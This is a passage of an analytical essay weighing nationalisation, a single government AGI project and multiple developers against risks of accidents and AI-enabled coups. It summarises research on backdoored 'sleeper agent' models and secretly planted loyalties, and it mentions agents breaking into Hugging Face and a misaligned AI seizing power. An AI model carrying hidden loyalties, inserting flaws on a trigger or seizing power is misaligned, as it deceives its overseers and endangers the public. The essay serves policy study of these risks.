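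Private owners can also push a chatbot towards their own politics, and the First Amendment doesn't stop them. But a user who dislikes one company's chatbot can switch to another. Switching would help less if the same commission had directors at every company. Non-voting shares would remove most of this danger.

### Taking over the companies if they fail

In August Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed a different kind of public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that the two developers may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train and out of date within months, and competitors give away similar ones. They say the government should take over the companies if investors abandon them.

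It would then split each company in two. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, with strict rules on what they could charge. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and staff would earn civil service pay.

This avoids much of the conflict in the senator's plan, because a national laboratory has no share price to protect. It also avoids seizing a successful business. The senator's fund could not pay for the rescue, because his bill forbids using its money to save failing AI companies.

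But the condition hasn't been met, since investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November. If they later changed their minds, the government would have to deal with the company's creditors and its enormous computing contracts. Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave, but their plan depends heavily on those researchers' skills.

Their June essay suggests that governments could build public models to compete with private ones, which wouldn't require anyone to fail. Switzerland has done this with a model called Apertus. Its makers have been open about how they trained it, and it complies with European copyright rules. But it performs well below the best American models, and closing that gap would take far more money and computing power than Switzerland has put in.

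## The proposal for a single government-led AI project

Senator Sanders's bill would keep the AI companies separate and make the public half-owner of each. A more drastic proposal would combine the most advanced AI work into a single government-led project. Its supporters are usually thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat people at every kind of mental work, and of the superintelligence they expect to follow.

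The idea has had some official backing. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

### Three versions of the project

The best-known forecast is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that some kind of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading developers would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thought the government might not own any of the project and could instead contract with the companies, much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also thought the companies could sell civilian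 products once the most dangerous period was over.

He expected fear, mostly among officials, to start the project. He compared this to early 2020, when American leaders dismissed Covid for weeks, then shut down the country and spent more than a tenth of its annual output. One shock he imagined was an AI hacking critical systems by itself.

The first big shock, close to the kind Aschenbrenner describes, came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The White House responded with a voluntary accord and a task force that has no statutory authority. That is far less government action than his account would suggest, but it doesn't refute his forecast, because the forecast runs to 2028 and the break-in didn't take down a power grid.

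Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such predictions are "performative", meaning they help create the dangerous world they describe. If officials in Washington and Beijing both believe that a military race to superintelligence is inevitable, each side has a reason to start one. The objection is fair, especially because he spends much of the chapter arguing that the project is the only sane option.

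A second version would include other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States under American security, and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build bigger data centres and absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers could help by selling their best chips first, and eventually only, to the partnership.

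Belfield ranks this proposal against a private project and a purely American one, with 1 as the best:

| Quality | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements. The national project ranks poorly because other countries would fear it and its own leaders could misuse it. Belfield thinks involving allies would make a surprise attack less likely, since a president would struggle to persuade them and the companies to join one in secret.

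But he also expects Washington to make the final decisions, while the allies could only offer advice or leave. The allies have some bargaining power, because the Netherlands and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry. American officials still might not treat them as partners. In June 2026, officials made no exception for allies when they cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable.

Belfield also argued that governments would need to share the cost, because a data centre for the largest training runs of 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic, a private developer, has reportedly made computing commitments on that scale by itself.

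Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has considered similar coalitions. It tentatively concludes in a working note that an international AGI project is feasible and desirable. Its researchers have also discussed an "Intelsat model", named after the international satellite organisation. According to Forethought's podcast, this model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. The membership rules could matter a great deal, because the first project to build AGI might gradually become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough, a possibility raised in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*.

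Hastings-Woodhouse describes a third version, a project under direct US government control with safety features built in from the start. She takes no position on whether the government should create one. Her most important recommendation is that its leaders stay willing to give up the race if they find they can't build AGI safely, though this would be hard for people whose budget depends on winning.

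She also describes a way to create a single project without seizing any company. The president might use the largely untested allocation power in the Defense Production Act to direct most of the advanced chips to the government's project, which would leave competitors unable to train frontier models. She acknowledges that this might not work without support from Congress or the courts.

### Why a full takeover looks unlikely

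The strongest argument for expecting soft nationalisation instead is that a full takeover would be extremely expensive and the government doesn't need one.

Buying the leading AI companies at market prices would cost a government trillions of dollars, and taking them without paying would lead to years of lawsuits. Google and Meta have also built AI into the rest of their businesses, so officials could not easily separate it. Belfield adds that technology companies make up around a third of the value of the main American share index, so a takeover could cause a crash, which no president wants.

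Officials could get much of what they want with less intervention than a single government-led project would require. They could station inspectors inside developers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations, or require approval for the largest training runs and the most sensitive customers. In an emergency they could go further. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while the companies' shares continued to trade.

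So far, events fit this view better than Aschenbrenner's. In 2026 the government used contracts, export controls and informal requests to influence several developers, but did not merge any of them.

The two predictions overlap, because Aschenbrenner's project could consist entirely of contracts with private companies, which would be soft nationalisation. Their important disagreement is over whether the leading developers will remain separate and able to compete.

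*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) argues that there is no strong economic reason to expect only one project. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both still profit. American competition law also discourages monopolies.

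### The case for one project

Supporters mainly argue that a single project would race less, protect its models better and answer to someone with a legitimate claim to be in charge.

Anthropic took a commercial risk in 2026 by slowing down alone. According to the argument about racing, a single American project would have no domestic competitors, so it could stop for three months to investigate a worrying test result. It could also combine every company's chips, get further ahead of China and then use some of that lead to be careful.

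The lead might not grow, however. Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably respond by speeding up and merging its developers. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A big government project would be more bureaucratic and could produce fewer new ideas. Leaders who had justified the project by promising to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial moment, even if they were far ahead.

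Competition also has some safety benefits. Developers look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. A law that imposed the same waiting period on all developers could reduce domestic racing without a merger.

The stronger argument for a government project is security. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand Chinese spies who made stealing its models their top priority. A government project could vet its researchers, monitor them constantly and make them work in sealed rooms without their phones. Belfield warns that this would drive some of them away and slow the research. Citizenship rules would also exclude many of the best people in a field that depends on immigrants.

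A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, but it would also be the most attractive target in the world. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the developers would probably do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal gangs and small states, than to stop China. China could respond to better security by putting more effort into theft, where a small state might give up.

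Better guards also can't secure a data centre built with compromised parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project using today's supply chains could install Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices inside its own data centres. Moving production of the parts to the United States would take years.

The accountability argument is mainly about who should command a very powerful weapon. Aschenbrenner compares private superintelligence to letting Elon Musk control the nuclear arsenal. He says Americans rely on elected leaders, courts, laws and generals who will refuse illegal orders to prevent the misuse of nuclear weapons, rather than giving several companies their own bombs. He adds that AI companies' special governance systems collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was presumably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take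 him back within days.

### The case for keeping rivals

Hadshar and Davidson think merging Western developers into one project is "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain. They worry most about concentration of power.

Today, if OpenAI misrepresented what its best model could do, Anthropic and Google would have the expertise to notice and a commercial reason to say so. In a single project, almost everyone with that expertise would work for the organisation they needed to expose. Competition also pushes companies to offer customers good products quickly and cheaply. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models and could keep them for itself.

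The president could also supervise a single project more closely. Any government will work closely with the developers of such important technology, but a president can't closely supervise five of them. A company with its own customers and shareholders can also refuse him more easily than a government project can, as Anthropic showed when it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

The design of a single project could reduce these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But they think competition is more reliable than a rule requiring this, since a company must keep selling its products to survive, while a government can repeal the rule.

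They list several ways they could be wrong, including that only a single project might be secure enough, or that regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. They also put the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept all of their arguments about power and still prefer a single project because it seemed safer.

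They also say that how well either arrangement is designed and run matters more than which one is chosen, so five well-regulated companies would be better than one unaccountable agency, and a carefully limited public project would be better than five reckless companies. This is probably right, but the number of developers still matters. Both arrangements depend on a competent government, and an incompetent or malicious one could do much more harm if it controlled everything.

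### How AI could make coups easier

A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to make arrests and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the troops were slow to act, and within hours legislators got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

AI systems could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers, police and officials. A leader would then no longer have to persuade large numbers of people to help. The systems could be numerous and work all day, and they would have no relatives among the protesters.

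Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, identify three things that would make such a coup more likely.

The first risk is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Designers choose whom an AI system obeys, so it may have no equivalent of a soldier's oath to defend the constitution. A president or general could replace staff with systems that follow even his illegal orders. He could do this gradually and defend each step as a way to save money or respond faster in a war.

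The second is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI project, or a few of its engineers, could secretly train a model to serve them. The model would behave normally in tests, and the army might then install it in thousands of drones. If it also helped to build later models, it could pass on the same loyalty. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a crude version is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

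The third is exclusive access. A small group might control AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, military strategy, persuasion or designing weapons, and could use it to gain money, information and influence until nobody could resist. This would be most dangerous if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a lead of a few months could then become enormous.

A single government-led project would probably make all three more likely. The president would have more direct control over the AI that the army and civil service used. Fewer outsiders would know how to find a hidden loyalty, and no rival would have an equally good model.

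Competition between AI projects wouldn't remove the danger of a coup, because an executive at a private company could still plant a hidden loyalty in a model that the army later bought. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of private coup and uses it as an argument for government control. Davidson and his colleagues fear coups by people in government as well as in private companies.

Aschenbrenner's side of this argument is weaker because the safeguards he trusts include generals who refuse illegal orders, and AI soldiers would make those generals much less important. The institutions that have restrained governments for centuries did so when governments needed people to carry out their orders. The American constitution's long record is therefore weaker evidence about how well it would restrain a government with AI workers. This does not mean that private companies would be safer.

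All of this depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Current models can't run an army, and a coup against armed people would probably also require large numbers of capable robots. Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of such a coup, because there are no past cases.

### An example with invented numbers

The choice between one project and several can be written as a calculation. The numbers here are invented to show how the argument works.

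If each developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophic accident, a single project carries a 2 percent annual risk. With five independent developers, the chance that all of them avoid an accident that year is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 percent, which leaves a 9.6 percent risk that at least one has an accident.

Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each year that someone uses a lone project to seize power, but only a 1 percent chance if there are rivals. The last row of the table halves both figures.

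| | One project | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an accident | 2% | 9.6% |
| Total if the risk of a seizure is 10% or 1% | 12% | 10.6% |
| Total if the risk of a seizure is 5% or 0.5% | 7% | 10.1% |

The totals are rough, because adding the risks counts years with both disasters twice. Five developers are slightly safer with the first pair of guesses, and one project is clearly safer with the second. Merging the developers lowers the risk of an accident by 7.6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of a seizure by less than that. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the increase would be that small.

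The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Shared mistakes.** Developers copy each other's methods, so they might all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, five would be no more likely to have an accident than one, and five would be safer with either pair of guesses, by 3 percent to 12 or by 2.5 percent to 7.
- **Competition.** Racing could make each developer more careless. If it raised the yearly risk from 2 to 3 percent, five developers would have a 14.1 percent chance of an accident.
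- **The number of models.** A merged project with five times as many chips might train as many dangerous models as five companies would have done. The risk of an accident might then fall very little.
- **Other countries.** An American merger does nothing to prevent an accident in China, and it could cause one if Chinese developers hurried to catch up.
- **Severity.** The sum treats an accident and a dictatorship as equally bad. If one of them killed everyone and the other lasted for ten years, a fair comparison would give them very different weights.

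One of these dangers can also lead to the other. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI with a great deal of power and could not easily have other people supervise it. A misaligned AI might then seize power for itself.

Finally, both totals are far too high. If the yearly risks in the first comparison continued for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 72 percent with one project and 67 percent with five developers. Anyone who believed numbers like these should shift effort from choosing between the two arrangements to reducing the risks in both.

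### What if governments lose the power to stop AI?

A government can also have too little control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

His proposed system would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they left the factory. They would also restrict research that made it possible to train powerful models with less computing power, and inspectors from other countries would check compliance. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

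Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make this harder or impossible. He considers four reversible, such as growing political influence for AI companies, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody monitors. The other five are almost impossible to undo. They include the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it.

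A developer can't prove it has deleted a model. Training leaves many copies on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A frontier model might need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, a government would have to watch small groups of chips as well as huge data centres.

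Better training methods also weaken any limit on computing power. Nobody knows how quickly they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, but Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the slow end of that range, and one at the fast end.

Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing reliable ways to monitor what chips are doing, and making developers report dangerous capabilities. These steps would not stop AI development today, so they look worthwhile even for people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary. The plan's weak point is getting countries to agree. He notes that the Soviet Union and the United States accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear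 weapons sites despite deep distrust, but he admits that today's leaders are unlikely to do the same for AI.

Barnett's worry does not directly justify a single project. Such a project would gather chips in fewer places, making them easier for the government to monitor, but it would also put the most important chips inside secret military sites, where Chinese inspectors could not go. Beijing would have little reason to stop its own research if it could not check whether Washington had stopped.

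### Too much state or too little

Some of Barnett's measures, such as tracking every large group of chips and regularly interviewing researchers about their work, would give a government powers it could also use against critics.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier address this problem in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They use an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong. The state must be able to enforce laws and protect people, and society must be able to restrain the state.

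AGI could push a country out of this corridor in either direction. A state that used it for surveillance and law enforcement could become despotic. Officials now choose which minor offences to ignore, partly because they don't have time to pursue them all, but an automated agency could pursue every one. In the other direction, companies, gangs or individuals with powerful AI could become so independent of the state that it could no longer govern them.

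In 2026, the Fable order and Google's long silence about its models' break-ins showed both dangers. The government was very powerful when it knew about a problem and wanted to act, but it had no reliable way to learn about problems.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend technical safeguards, rules that can adapt as AI changes, and institutions that use AI but keep people meaningfully in charge. These recommendations are sensible but general. The hard part is giving the state better information about AI without giving any one person in government the power to use AI as they like.

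### Checks on a single project

Congress could set limits before a project began. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what those models may do. Congress would need to grant that authority by statute, because a president could ignore a board that could only advise. Congress could also make the project's funding expire every year.

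Congress can't supervise a project it doesn't know about, though. Belfield notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid its funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. Courts have the same problem, because they need someone to bring a case, and the targets of a secret AI system might not know they had grounds to sue.

Auditors and staff could provide some of the missing information. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe before each new stage. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause. An employee who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve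 the complaint, not just record it.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These are good protections against an accident that the leaders want to prevent. They would do much less against leaders who planned to misuse the project, because most of the warnings would go to those leaders. Congress or an independent inspector would need to receive the warnings directly, and the law would have to protect the employees who sent them.

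Outsiders could be given access to the AI itself as well as reports about it. Davidson and his colleagues recommend giving several institutions access to the best AI, so that legislators, judges and auditors could use it to examine what the president's systems were doing. They also recommend that the military buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one model could not affect every weapon. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading project sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would limit the project's lead, but the government would have to accept weaker security, because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen.

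Another option is to build a veto into the chips. Belfield describes hardware that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. If Congress or an ally held one of the keys, a president could not secretly train a new model. But nobody has a version ready for use across the industry, and the hardware would not stop a president from misusing an existing model.

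A model that refuses illegal orders is the most direct replacement for the soldier who disobeys them. Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even when the head of the government or the company that made them gives the order. Designers would have to protect this behaviour, since someone with access to the weights could retrain the model. A plotter could also split the plan into harmless-looking tasks or describe it as a response to an emergency. But a model that was too suspicious might refuse a lawful order in a war.

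American law is not well prepared for models trained to refuse illegal orders, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic allows the government to treat such training as manipulation. A company that trained its model to refuse a president's illegal orders would have to hope that the courts later agreed the orders were illegal.
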